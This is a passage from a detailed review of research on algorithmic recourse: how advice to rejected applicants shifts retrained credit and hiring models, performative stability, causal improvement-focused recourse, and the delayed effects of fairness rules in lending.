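| Label for everyone else | Unchanged from the dataset | Set by the same ranking |
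| Models | Logistic regression, neural network, ensemble | Logistic regression, neural network |
| Datasets | Four synthetic, three real | One synthetic, two real |

In both programs, the labels for people who took recourse come from the model. Altmeyer and colleagues count someone as qualified because the model now accepts them, and list this among the study's limitations. Liu and colleagues use the model to relabel the whole pool every round, so recorded outcomes such as repayment are not used after the initial training.

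### What retraining did to the standard

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the drift with a linear classifier and the Wachter generator. People who take recourse end up in a cluster just past the boundary. Because the program labels them all qualified, retraining moves the boundary towards the rejected group. The next batch has a shorter distance to cover and ends up closer to the rejected group, so retraining moves the boundary further in the same direction. A bank using this classifier would lend to more people, but its borrowers would be less creditworthy on average.

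The main experiments measure how much the model changed and how much accuracy it lost, but not which way the boundary moved. The evidence for the direction therefore comes from the illustration and the logic of the label rule.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of accepted people who belong in the accepted class with the share of that class that the model accepts. They calculated it on a test sample that they left unchanged throughout, so a fall in the F-score means that the model got worse at classifying people who had changed nothing. It doesn't show whether the people who took recourse would have repaid.

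On the synthetic dataset with overlapping classes, the F-score fell by around 5 to 10 percentage points with the latent-space generators, which did the least damage. The original and retrained models classified up to nearly 25 percent of individuals differently. On another synthetic dataset, in which a straight line separates the classes, the model shifted substantially but lost almost no accuracy. A gap between the classes would explain this, because the boundary could move within it without misclassifying anyone. Among the real datasets, the average loss was largest on the credit card default data, at more than 10 points. The initial model was also weakest on that dataset. Losses were generally larger with logistic regression than with the neural networks.

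Altmeyer and colleagues expected realistic recommendations to help, because people who come to resemble the accepted class should disturb the model less than people who stop at its edge. The latent-space generators produced the smallest model shifts on the synthetic data. On the real datasets, the team found no evidence that these generators reduced model shifts, and they changed the distribution of features far more than the other generators did. The team thinks this is probably because the extra neural network has more trouble learning the structure of real records. Their summary still says that latent-space search has a general dampening effect, which the results on real datasets don't support.

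In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the model at first accepts about half of a fixed test sample from the original population. By round 30 the boundary has moved up, and by round 70 the model rejects most of the sample. Liu and colleagues define the test acceptance rate as the number of people accepted divided by the number rejected, so 0.25 means that 20 percent are accepted. The rate generally starts above 0.5 and falls close to zero within a few rounds on all three datasets. The highest remaining value is about 0.25, for the neural network on synthetic data.

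Half the pool gets a place every round, but the places go to people who improved their features in earlier rounds and to newcomers who take recourse. A newcomer who does nothing is competing with both. In the earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported that recourse took more effort for newcomers than for people already in the pool, and that newcomers failed more often.

The failure rate is the share of people who take recourse in one round and are rejected by the next model, roughly the reverse of recourse reliability. It was 31 to 34 percent with logistic regression and 46 to 65 percent with the neural network, depending on the dataset. The average cost of recourse was also higher with the neural network, at 1.22 to 1.46 compared with 0.60 to 0.98. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's flexibility. It adapts more to each new set of labels, so it changes more between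 the time people receive advice and the time the lender judges them.

Two of the other measures need care. The first is the "standard", which Liu and colleagues define as the model's average score on the test sample, with a lower average meaning a stricter model. In practice they track the model's raw output, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1. This can change which of two models counts as stricter, although they argue that it doesn't, because the conversion preserves the order of one person's scores but not always the order of averages. Suppose one model gives two people raw outputs of −10 and 1, and another gives both people −2. The first model is stricter by average raw output (−4.5 compared with −2) but more lenient by average score (0.37 compared with 0.12). The acceptance rates are better evidence that the standard rose.

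The other measure is accuracy on recent rounds. The labels in those rounds come from the model's own earlier rankings, so high accuracy means the current model's predictions match those of its recent versions. With the standard method, the neural network scored best on this measure in later rounds, by which time it accepted almost no one from the original population and had largely stopped changing.

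### Ten applicants and three label rules

An invented example, from neither paper, isolates the effect of the label rule. Ten applicants have scores of 1 to 10. The lender accepts the top five and sets its boundary at 5.5, halfway between the lowest accepted score and the highest rejected one. The applicants at 3, 4 and 5 take recourse and move to 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. The scores are now 1, 2, 6, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The lender retrains by placing the boundary halfway between the qualified and the unqualified.

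If all three movers count as qualified, as in the simulation by Altmeyer and colleagues, only the applicants at 1 and 2 are unqualified. The boundary falls to 4, halfway between 2 and 6. A newcomer with a score of 5 would now get in without changing anything.

If only the top five count as qualified, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the lowest qualified score is 6.3 and the highest unqualified score is 6.2, so the boundary rises to 6.25. The applicant at 6, whose score has not changed, loses their place, and two of the three movers are still rejected despite their effort.

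A second round continues both trends. Under the first rule, suppose the applicant at 2 moves to 4.6, just past the new boundary. Only the applicant at 1 is still unqualified, and the boundary falls to 2.8. Under the second rule, suppose the applicants at 6, 6.1 and 6.2 pass their new boundary by the same margins as the first three movers, reaching 6.85, 6.95 and 7.05. The fifth-highest score is now 7 and the sixth is 6.95, so the boundary rises to 6.975.

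Part of the difference comes from how many people each rule labels as qualified. Under the first rule, eight of the ten are qualified after one round and nine after two. When classes overlap, a classifier trained on data with very few rejected people tends to accept more borderline cases, regardless of where the movers end up. The second rule always labels five people as qualified, so each new mover who enters the top five pushes someone else into the unqualified group.

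In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) simulated credit scoring under a third assumption, that people change their features but keep their original labels. In the example, the movers at 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 then remain unqualified and the applicant at 6 remains qualified, so no boundary sorts all ten correctly. The boundary with the fewest mistakes lies between 6.3 and 7 (midpoint 6.65) and wrongly rejects only the applicant at 6. The standard can therefore rise even when places are unlimited, if recourse changes people's features without changing whether they repay.

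The right rule depends on where an institution gets its labels. A lender observes repayment, so its labels would follow the first rule if everyone who took recourse repaid, and the third if their repayment didn't improve. The central question for lending is therefore whether recourse makes people more qualified. The top-five rule suits an employer that trains screening software on its own past shortlists, which show only whom it chose. It is a poor fit for a lender because it treats people who missed out for lack of places as if they had defaulted.

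### What else could explain the split

The example shows that different label rules can produce opposite results, but it doesn't establish that they caused these two studies to disagree, because neither team tried the other's rule. The studies also differ in capacity, population turnover, the share of people who move and how far they move. The data is a less likely explanation, since both teams used the same public dataset of credit card defaults.

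Liu and colleagues varied several settings in their simulation. The standard rose more when more people took recourse and when people aimed for a higher score, and it rose less when there were more places. It also rose more when a larger share of the pool came from the original population, which is surprising because one might expect a steady supply of unchanged people to hold the standard down.

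They also prove part of the upward drift for logistic regression. If at least one person who took recourse reaches the top k, there is a stricter model that fits the new labels more accurately than the current one. In the example of ten applicants, under the top-five rule, a boundary of 5.5 would misclassify the applicants at 6, 6.1 and 6.2, while a boundary of 6.25 would misclassify nobody. They further find that people who take recourse and are still rejected make the retrained model stricter, because their records now combine good features with a rejection.

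The proofs do not cover every case. When someone who took recourse displaces a person who previously had a place, the standard can rise or fall, depending on the features of both. For example, it tends to fall if the displaced person's value on a feature was less than half of the other person's value before recourse. Liu and colleagues leave the general direction as an open question. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models competition of this kind, in which everyone can take recourse but only a fraction can succeed.

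Both teams have published their code, so a researcher could test these explanations fairly easily by swapping the two label rules and leaving everything else alone. If the boundary changed direction in both programs, the label rule would be the main cause. If it didn't, the researcher would next change the number of places.

### The proposed remedies

Altmeyer and colleagues treat the drift as what economists call an external cost. A person who makes the smallest change that earns acceptance saves effort, but the resulting shift in the model affects the lender and other applicants. A generator normally looks for new features that satisfy the model at the lowest cost to the individual, and the team adds a term for the cost to others:

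minimise: prediction loss + λ₁ × individual cost + λ₂ × external cost

The prediction loss is small when the model gives the person the desired result, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two costs. The team tested two versions of the external cost. ClaPROAR penalises recommendations on which the current classifier has a high loss. Gravitational penalises distance from the average member of the accepted class, which draws people well inside that class. The team also tried the simpler option of requiring a higher score before a recommendation counts as successful.

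All three remedies require more of the applicant. On the synthetic data with overlapping classes, they reduced the shifts at least as well as latent-space search, and combining them with latent-space search reduced the shifts further. The results on real data were weaker. ClaPROAR limited the loss of accuracy on two of the three datasets, Give Me Some Credit and California Housing. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest the effects may have been smaller because fewer people received recourse.

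The remedies change where people end up, but not how the program labels them. In the example with ten applicants, sending all three movers to 8 would still leave only 1 and 2 in the unqualified group and lower the boundary to 4. Real data are messier, and the experiments show that the distance people move matters there. But when the population is closed and everyone who takes recourse joins the accepted class, no recommendation, however demanding, stops the rejected class from emptying.

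Liu and colleagues change what the lender does. Their first remedy, Fair-top-k, chooses at random among the candidates instead of giving every place to the highest scorers, with better odds for people whose features are unusual in the pool. This prevents applicants who have all followed the same advice from taking all the places. Random selection leaves accepted and rejected people with similar scores, so the program also deletes some of the rejected people who scored above 0.5 from the training data.

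The second remedy, Dynamic Continual Learning, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered in recent rounds. The penalty grows when the accepted and rejected groups become harder to tell apart, since a model retrained on such data could change a lot.

| Dataset and model | Recourse cost, standard method | Recourse cost, both remedies | Failure rate, standard method | Failure rate, both remedies |
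|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.15 | 32% | 41% |
| Synthetic, neural network | 1.46 | 0.61 | 65% | 53% |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.42 | 34% | 43% |
| Credit, neural network | 1.24 | 0.26 | 46% | 47% |
| Credit card defaults, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.18 | 31% | 45% |
| Credit card defaults, neural network | 1.22 | 0.40 | 49% | 58% |

Together, the remedies made the changes people needed to make 57 to 79 percent smaller. But the failure rate, the share of people rejected after making their changes, rose in five of the six cases, by up to 14 percentage points. In the earlier version, Fair-top-k kept the ratio of accepted to rejected people near 0.5 on the Credit dataset, so about a third of the original population could still be accepted. The standard for acceptance still rose under every method when there were places for less than 30 percent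 of the pool.

The deletion step may explain much of the improvement. In the example, eight applicants are above the old boundary of 5.5 after recourse. Suppose the lender picks any five of them and deletes the other three from its records. The only rejected applicants left in the records are those at 1 and 2, and the new boundary falls to between 4 and 4.15, compared with 6.25 under the ordinary top-five rule, which fills the same number of places. This partly supports the idea that the label rule drives the result, but Fair-top-k also changes who gets the places.

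Random selection would be hard to defend to applicants. Two people with the same score could get different decisions, and an applicant could lose a place to someone with a lower score but rarer features. Liu and colleagues do not measure whether the people chosen this way would repay a loan or do a job well.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Neither simulation comes with a guarantee that the model will eventually stop changing. The best-known condition for that comes from Perdomo and colleagues, who study retraining when the data depend on the model in use. Write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people generate in response to that model. Each round, the lender picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the data from the last model:

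θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly people react to the model. If two models' weights are a distance of 1 apart, the datasets they produce differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one dataset into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The sharper the rise, the more precisely the data determine the best weights. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change.

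Each retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to the stable model. If this fraction is 0.5, a model that starts 8 units away is at most 4 units away after one round, 2 after two and 1 after three. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, the model may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example, in which every outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

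Their credit simulation used records of 18,357 borrowers, who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers could change those features only slightly, but not when they could change them a lot. Meeting the theoretical condition guarantees that retraining will settle even in the worst case, so retraining that violates it may still settle. In a variant where the model takes one small step per round instead of retraining fully, the model settled when borrowers reacted weakly, even though none of those runs met the corresponding condition.

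*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that there is no guarantee unless all three assumptions hold: the loss curves sharply enough, the loss is smooth, and the reaction is weak enough. The neural networks in both recourse simulations generally fail the first, because their loss surfaces can have many low points. The top-k rule can violate the third, because in a finite pool a tiny change in the weights can swap two people around the cutoff. This reverses both their labels at once, and no fixed ε bounds a jump like that.

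More basically, the theorem requires a model to produce the same data every time a lender uses it. Both simulations break this requirement because people keep their new features. The first time the lender uses a boundary of 5.5 on the ten applicants, three people move. If it uses the same boundary again, those three already pass, so the data are different. A simulation would meet the requirement if everyone returned to their original features before each round, as in the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. A researcher could then check the condition directly if the classifier and the label rule met the other assumptions.

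*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition when part of the data doesn't respond to the model. If that part makes up a share α, the quantity that must be below 1 becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so with α = 0.5 people can react twice as strongly before the condition fails. This doesn't apply to the simulation by Liu and colleagues, even though it redraws half the pool from the original population. Those newcomers can take recourse as soon as they arrive, so they do respond to the model, and the people carried over keep their history.

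Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine whether the stable model is strict or lenient, or whether it is good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best possible one when reactions are weak and the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data it produces. The drift that Altmeyer and colleagues describe could also end in a stable model of little use to a lender. Once everyone in a closed population has taken recourse and counts as qualified, a model that accepts everybody fits the records perfectly, and retraining gives no reason to change it.

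## Recourse with a causal model of who is qualified

The label rules in both retraining simulations fixed in advance whether recourse makes people more qualified. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the answer from a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which features affect which others and which affect qualification. When a simulated applicant changes one feature, the program recalculates everything that depends on it, including whether the applicant is now qualified.

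Their main example is a company that screens applicants for software engineering interviews. In its past records, qualified people tend to have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The degree is a cause of qualification, because studying for it teaches people to build software. GitHub activity is an effect, because skilled people write a lot of code. A model can use either to predict who is qualified. But an applicant advised to get the degree would become a better engineer by earning it, while one advised to be more active on GitHub could just install a tool that makes trivial daily changes to their account, which wouldn't improve their skills.

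Researchers call the first kind of response "improvement" and the second "gaming". If many applicants game the GitHub feature, it stops predicting skill. The retrained model then gives it little weight and rejects the people who followed the advice. In the earlier example with ten applicants, the lender also rejects all three movers if they did not become qualified, because the best boundary rises to about 6.65.

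### Three kinds of advice

König and colleagues compare three methods of generating advice. Each selects the lowest-cost action that meets a condition. The applicant's features are x, an action is a, and its cost is c. L̂ is the model's decision and L is whether the applicant is really qualified, with 1 meaning yes for both. A superscript p marks values after recourse, do(a) means that the applicant carries out action a, and t is a target probability.

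- Counterfactual explanation: minimise c(x, x′) subject to L̂(x′) = 1
- Causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The Wachter generator gives counterfactual explanations, which are still a popular choice in research on the long-term dynamics of recourse, according to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). Unlike causal recourse, these explanations ignore how one feature affects another.

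Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the difference with a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. She needs an extra 0.5 of income if her spending stays the same, but an extra 1 if she spends half of any increase.

Causal recourse predicts the effect of an action more accurately, but it is still designed to get the applicant accepted. It will recommend the GitHub tool if that takes less effort than a degree. Improvement-focused recourse is designed to make the applicant qualified. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), also with König as lead author, introduced this method. In its tests, the other two methods produced improvement rates close to zero wherever gaming was possible and worthwhile, though improvement took more effort.

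Each causal method has two versions. The individualised version uses everything in a person's record and requires the full equations. The subpopulation version requires only the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. It predicts the average result for people who match the person on the features that the action cannot affect.

### When advice survives retraining

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if retraining on the data it produces does not turn an acceptance into a rejection. In symbols, the condition is L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x), where L̂ᵐ is the best model for a mixture of records from before and after recourse. It must hold for everyone in the group under study and for any mixture proportions. A performatively stable model meets this condition because retraining leaves it unchanged. The reverse is not true, since a model can change without hurting anyone who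 took the advice.

Let A be the action that a person takes on advice, which may be no action at all. Advice is performatively valid if

A ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ

This means that among people whose features are now the same, knowing who took recourse does not help predict who is qualified, so retraining should not change how the model treats them.

The main theorem identifies what can break this condition. It assumes that there are no unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors that influence several variables at once. With E for the features that are effects of qualification, only two links can then cause trouble:

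- E → A: the decision or the advice depends on an effect of qualification.
- A → Eᵖ: the advice changes a direct effect of qualification.

Either link makes failure possible but not certain. Advice to increase GitHub activity creates the link A → Eᵖ. König and colleagues work through an example of this kind, in which a psychiatric facility decides whether a patient may spend a day outside. The facility uses a general score and the result of a quick examination of the patient's mood, and higher is better for both. In their equations, the patient's true condition that day is the general score plus random variation, and the examination result is the true condition plus more random variation. The best model approves anyone whose two scores sum to at least zero.

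A patient with a general score of −1 therefore needs +1 on the examination. About half of the patients who get this result honestly are well enough to go out. Among those who have learned which answers to give, only 16 percent are, the same as for all patients with a general score of −1. In any mixture of the two groups, fewer than half are well enough, so the retrained model turns down everyone with those scores, including those who answered honestly.

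### How advice to get a degree can fail

The link E → A is harder to spot because it can invalidate advice even when everyone actually changes a cause of being qualified. König and colleagues show this with a version of the job example. Half of the applicants have a degree, and each person has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest, only the qualified are. The company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least one half.

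With 2,000 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

| Group | People | Qualified | First decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 1,000 | 550 | Accept |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 450 | 450 | Accept |
| No degree, inactive on GitHub | 550 | 0 | Reject |

Suppose all 550 rejected applicants get a degree. Their autonomy lies between 0 and 0.55, so only the 100 or so above 0.45 become qualified. The records now contain 1,550 people with degrees, of whom 650, or 42 percent, are qualified. The retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including the 1,000 who had one from the start. Even if only about 160 of the 550 took the advice, the qualified share of people with degrees would fall below one half.

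König and colleagues calculate the share of qualified people when those who took recourse make up a fifth of the degree holders. Their appendix gives 48.4 percent, although the terms in the calculation add up to 47.6. Both figures are below the threshold.

The advice fails because the company rejected these people for their inactivity on GitHub, which was an effect of their low autonomy. Once they have a degree, they become active like everyone else who has one, and their records no longer show that their autonomy is low.

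The definitions imply that the two versions of improvement-focused recourse would treat these applicants differently. The individualised version would estimate each applicant's chance of becoming qualified at 18 percent and, with a target of one half, would not recommend the degree. The subpopulation version requires less causal knowledge, but it has to ignore GitHub activity because getting a degree affects it. It would estimate the chance at 55 percent and wrongly recommend the degree to all 550.

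Either of two assumptions rules out this kind of failure, provided that the advice doesn't target effects. The first is that the unobserved influences are redrawn after recourse. If the 550 applicants received new levels of autonomy, about 55 percent of them would be qualified once they had a degree, the same as other degree holders. Such a redraw is plausible for a patient's mood but less so for autonomy. Many real cases fall in between, such as Plečko and colleagues' example of a student who retakes an exam with the same ability but different levels of sleep and stress.

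The other assumption is that the unobserved influences stay the same and that the records reveal as much about them after recourse as before. Suppose GitHub activity were a numerical score equal to the degree's contribution plus autonomy plus luck. Subtracting the degree's contribution would always leave autonomy plus luck, so the score would reveal as much about them after someone got a degree as before. König and colleagues prove that this holds for common additive and multiplicative equations. It fails in the degree example because every degree holder is active on GitHub, whatever their autonomy.

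### The experiments

König and colleagues tested the methods on five families of synthetic equations and on a dataset of college grades. They repeated each experiment ten times, generating advice for 5,000 rejected people per run in the synthetic settings and 1,000 in the college setting. They retrained the model on data, one third of which came from after recourse, then compared the original and retrained models' acceptance rates for recourse takers held out of the retraining. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

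| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse, individualised | Causal recourse, subpopulation | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
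| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

Improvement-focused advice still worked in the three synthetic families that the theory does not cover. The other methods nearly always failed, except in the setting with nonlinear equations and multiplicative noise. In that setting, people who took recourse were less likely to be qualified than others with the same features, but rarely by enough to change the decision. The paper's summary does not mention this exception.

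The design makes a clear contrast between the methods likely. Every setting has one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore recommend changing the effect, while improvement-focused recourse recommends changing the cause. The gap would shrink in a population where gaming was harder. The causal methods use the same graph or equations that generate the outcomes, so the experiments don't show what happens when the causal model is wrong. Places are unlimited, and the simulation ends after one round of advice and retraining.

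The college setting is only partly realistic. It uses real data, but König and colleagues assumed the causal graph and generated the students' responses from it. They took the graph from *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, in which Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) assume that scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, do not cause college grades. In König and colleagues' version, the effect variable depends on first-year college grades. Students take the SAT before college, so this makes sense only if the grades stand for an ability the students already had. Harris and colleagues also allow a student's background to influence both test scores and college grades, which makes background a hidden confounder of the kind that the theorem on performative validity rules out.

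### What recourse does to accuracy

Recourse advice can remain valid after a model is retrained and still leave a lender with more bad loans. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) study how recourse affects the error rate of a fixed model. They consider two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as others who already had the new features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying does not change.

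They prove that if the original model is the best possible, offering recourse raises the error rate in both cases. The easiest change that gets a person accepted moves them only to the decision boundary, where the chance of repayment is one half. This replaces a rejection that was probably correct with an acceptance that is as likely to be wrong as right.

Their example has two equally large classes of people whose features follow overlapping bell curves. Out of 100 applicants, the model accepts 50, of whom about 6 would default, and rejects 50, of whom about 6 would have repaid, so it makes about 12 mistakes. If all 50 rejected applicants take recourse and get a loan, about 25 of them default in the compliant case, and the total rises to 31 mistakes. In the defiant case, 44 of them default, and the total rises to 50.

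Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever the error rate rises, but this criterion doesn't count the additional loans that are repaid. In the compliant case, the number of people who would repay rises from 50 to 69, and the number who get a loan and repay it rises from 44 to 69. Whether that is worth 25 extra defaults depends on what a default costs the lender and the borrower. In the defiant case, only 6 more loans are repaid, and there are 44 extra defaults.

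In the experiments on real datasets, the error rate rose in most cases but not all. On US census data, for example, it fell from 15 to 5 percent for one type of model combined with the Wachter generator. The theory requires a model that is reasonably accurate on the people it rejects, which may explain the exceptions. The results are semi-synthetic, because a separate model supplied the outcomes of people who had changed their features.

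A lender that expects people to take recourse can raise its standard in advance. If everyone within a certain distance of the boundary will move up to it, the lender can shift the boundary by that distance and accept the same people as before. In the defiant case, where recourse doesn't make people more likely to repay, the error rate returns to its earlier level and the only lasting result is extra effort for applicants. In the compliant case, the people the lender accepts become more likely to repay.

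### Repeated rounds

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, add repeated retraining to a causal model of lending. In each round, the program draws a sample from the original population, and everyone takes the action that raises their score most, net of its cost. The program passes the changes through the causal graph, updates each person's true outcome and retrains the model. Because every round starts from the original population, the convergence theory of Perdomo and colleagues applies. Retraining is guaranteed to settle down, given enough data, if

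κ < γ/(βΛ)

κ measures how strongly people respond. Λ is larger when features strongly affect one another or are easy to change. As before, γ and β describe the shape of the loss.

The guarantee covers only values of κ up to about 0.00000001 on the two datasets, but retraining also converged at far higher values. On semi-synthetic loan data, it converged when κ was small but not when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On records of credit card clients in Taiwan, it converged within a few rounds at every value tested. The models it converged to had lower losses than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and the advantage grew with κ.

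These results depend heavily on the simplifying assumptions that the score is linear and everyone faces the same costs. Under them, everyone makes exactly the same change, whatever their starting features, so the ranking of applicants never changes. The model has no constant term, so retraining has to change its weights. With a constant term, retraining under the squared-error loss used in the experiments could absorb the whole shift into that term and leave the other weights unchanged. The outcomes in the Taiwan data are also scores from a logistic regression instead of recorded defaults, and the causal graph is again assumed.

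### Changes from outside

Advice can also stop working even if nobody retrains or games the model. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* examines this with a fixed classifier and a population whose features drift over time. For example, an applicant might spend two years building savings while a weak job market reduces her income. The paper proves that the best advice for a group stays the best if the population's features are stable over time. If they follow a trend, any fixed safety margin can turn out to be too small.

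The proposed remedy is to forecast the trend and choose advice that would still work at a set future date. In a simulation of loan applicants, this succeeded for 72 percent of people at step 100, compared with 39 percent for the best of the other methods. The standard deviation between runs was 41 percentage points. At step 50, the forecasting method succeeded for 82 percent, which was worse than most of the other methods, the best of which reached 92 percent. In a simulation of decisions about criminal defendants, it did worse than one other method at step 100 because it had underestimated the trend. The researchers added the trends themselves, so the percentages don't show how quickly advice stops working in a real loan market.

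### Data that could identify the causes

A lender that wanted to give improvement-focused advice would first need to know which features cause repayment, and it cannot learn this from its existing records. High card balances may cause default by using up a borrower's income, or they may be a symptom of some other problem. Harris and colleagues give the example of a lack of access to affordable credit, which increases people's debt and also makes them more likely to default.

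One proposal is to use changes in the decision rule as evidence of what causes outcomes. Suppose an employer varies the weight it gives to GitHub activity, independently of who is applying. Applicants become more active when the weight is high. If their later job performance does not improve, activity is not a cause of it. Instrumental variable regression applies this idea by first estimating how the rule changes people's features, and then how those changes affect outcomes. It can work despite hidden confounders, as long as the rule affects outcomes only through the measured features. In a semi-synthetic test, ordinary regression wrongly identified SAT scores as a cause of college grades, while this method did not.

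The method requires an outcome for every applicant, which a lender could get only by lending to some applicants who score below its threshold. An employer could get outcomes by giving every applicant the same skills test, including those it rejects.

A lender could also assign advice at random, telling some rejected borrowers to pay down their cards and others to build up savings. This would show which advice works better on average, but not what it would do for a particular person. Plečko and colleagues prove this with two causal models that produce identical records and experimental results. Suppose a course raises average skill from 0 to 1, and a job applicant with a skill of 0.5 needs 1 to qualify. In one model, she stays half a point above average and reaches 1.5. In the other, people above and below average swap places, so she ends up half a point below the new average, still at 0.5.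 The two populations look the same because as many people start above the average as below it.

To distinguish such cases, researchers need records of the same people before and after they act. Banks have some such records for people who reapply, but *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* notes that these are usually proprietary. They also leave out people who chose not to reapply. It would be better to assign advice at random and measure everyone before and after, whether or not they reapplied. An employer could do this more easily than a lender, because a skills test costs far less than a loan that might not be repaid.

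## Lending: from one round to many

Most recourse simulations stop following people once they get a loan. But repaying a loan usually improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting usually worsens it, and borrowers carry that change into their next application. This matters for fairness rules, which often lead a lender to accept more people from a disadvantaged group, including some who are less likely to repay. Researchers have built a series of simulations to find out whether such rules help the group. The results differ, and much of the difference comes from how much each simulation assumes a default harms the borrower.

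### One round of lending

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard formulation of the question. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who simulated repeated recourse.) A bank sees each applicant's credit score and sets a threshold for each of two groups. Borrowers who repay gain 75 points, borrowers who default lose 150, and rejected applicants keep their scores. The model stops after one round, and the outcome is the change in each group's average score.

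For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in score is zero when p, the chance of repaying, is 2/3. Someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, and someone with a 0.6 chance loses 15. A loan can therefore lower the expected score of a person who will probably repay it.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on applicants with a repayment probability above 0.8. If a default costs ten times as much, the break-even point is about 0.91. In both cases, the bank stops lending before its loans start to lower people's expected scores. Liu and colleagues assume this holds for every bank, so in their model a bank pursuing only profit never lowers a group's average score.

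The four-to-one bank turns down applicants whose chance of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8, although a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to them raises their group's average score. If the rule makes the bank lend to many people well below 2/3, the average falls.

The team compared demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, with equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among people who would repay. They applied both to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using the score distributions and repayment rates of white and Black Americans, and weighted the groups at 82 and 18 percent. Demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score with the four-to-one bank but not with the ten-to-one bank. Equality of opportunity did not lower the average with either bank, and with the four-to-one bank its effect on the Black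 group was similar to that of pure profit-seeking.

Demographic parity overshoots partly because the Black group is small. The bank raises the common acceptance rate until the expected profit on the next white applicant just covers the expected loss on the next Black applicant, with each weighted by group size (82 and 18 percent). If the next white applicant has a 0.85 chance of repaying, the bank expects to earn 0.25, because it earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It can then accept an expected loss of 1.14 on the next Black applicant, who would have a 0.57 chance of repaying. The loan lowers that applicant's expected score by about 21 points.

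The direction of the result depends on the values 75 and 150, and the paper gives no empirical source for them. WhyNot's *Delayed Impact*, a ready-made version of the simulation in a software library, nevertheless uses both as defaults, along with the four-to-one bank.

The repayment rates are real, but the model requires the probability of repaying one new loan, which is slightly different. In the data, a person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, so someone with five accounts has five chances to default. The outcome measure also leaves out what the borrower did with the money, so a loan that paid for a car to get to work counts as harmful if the borrower later defaulted.

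Liu and colleagues point out that a fairness rule that makes a bank lend more to a group is less likely to overshoot if the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend the group too little. They also propose dropping both rules and choosing the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. To do this, a bank would have to know how its loans affect borrowers.

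### Moving the break-even point

The 2/3 comes from the ratio of the two score changes. If repayment adds g points and default removes d, the borrower breaks even at a repayment probability of d/(d + g). Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, varied g while keeping d at 150. They also made rejection lower the score by 50 points, which reduces the break-even probability further, because the expected score change from a loan then only has to be better than a loss of 50. The break-even points in the table follow from their settings.

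| Points gained on repayment | Points lost on default | Break-even if rejection costs nothing | Break-even if rejection costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 150 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 | 150 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 | 150 | 50% | 33% |

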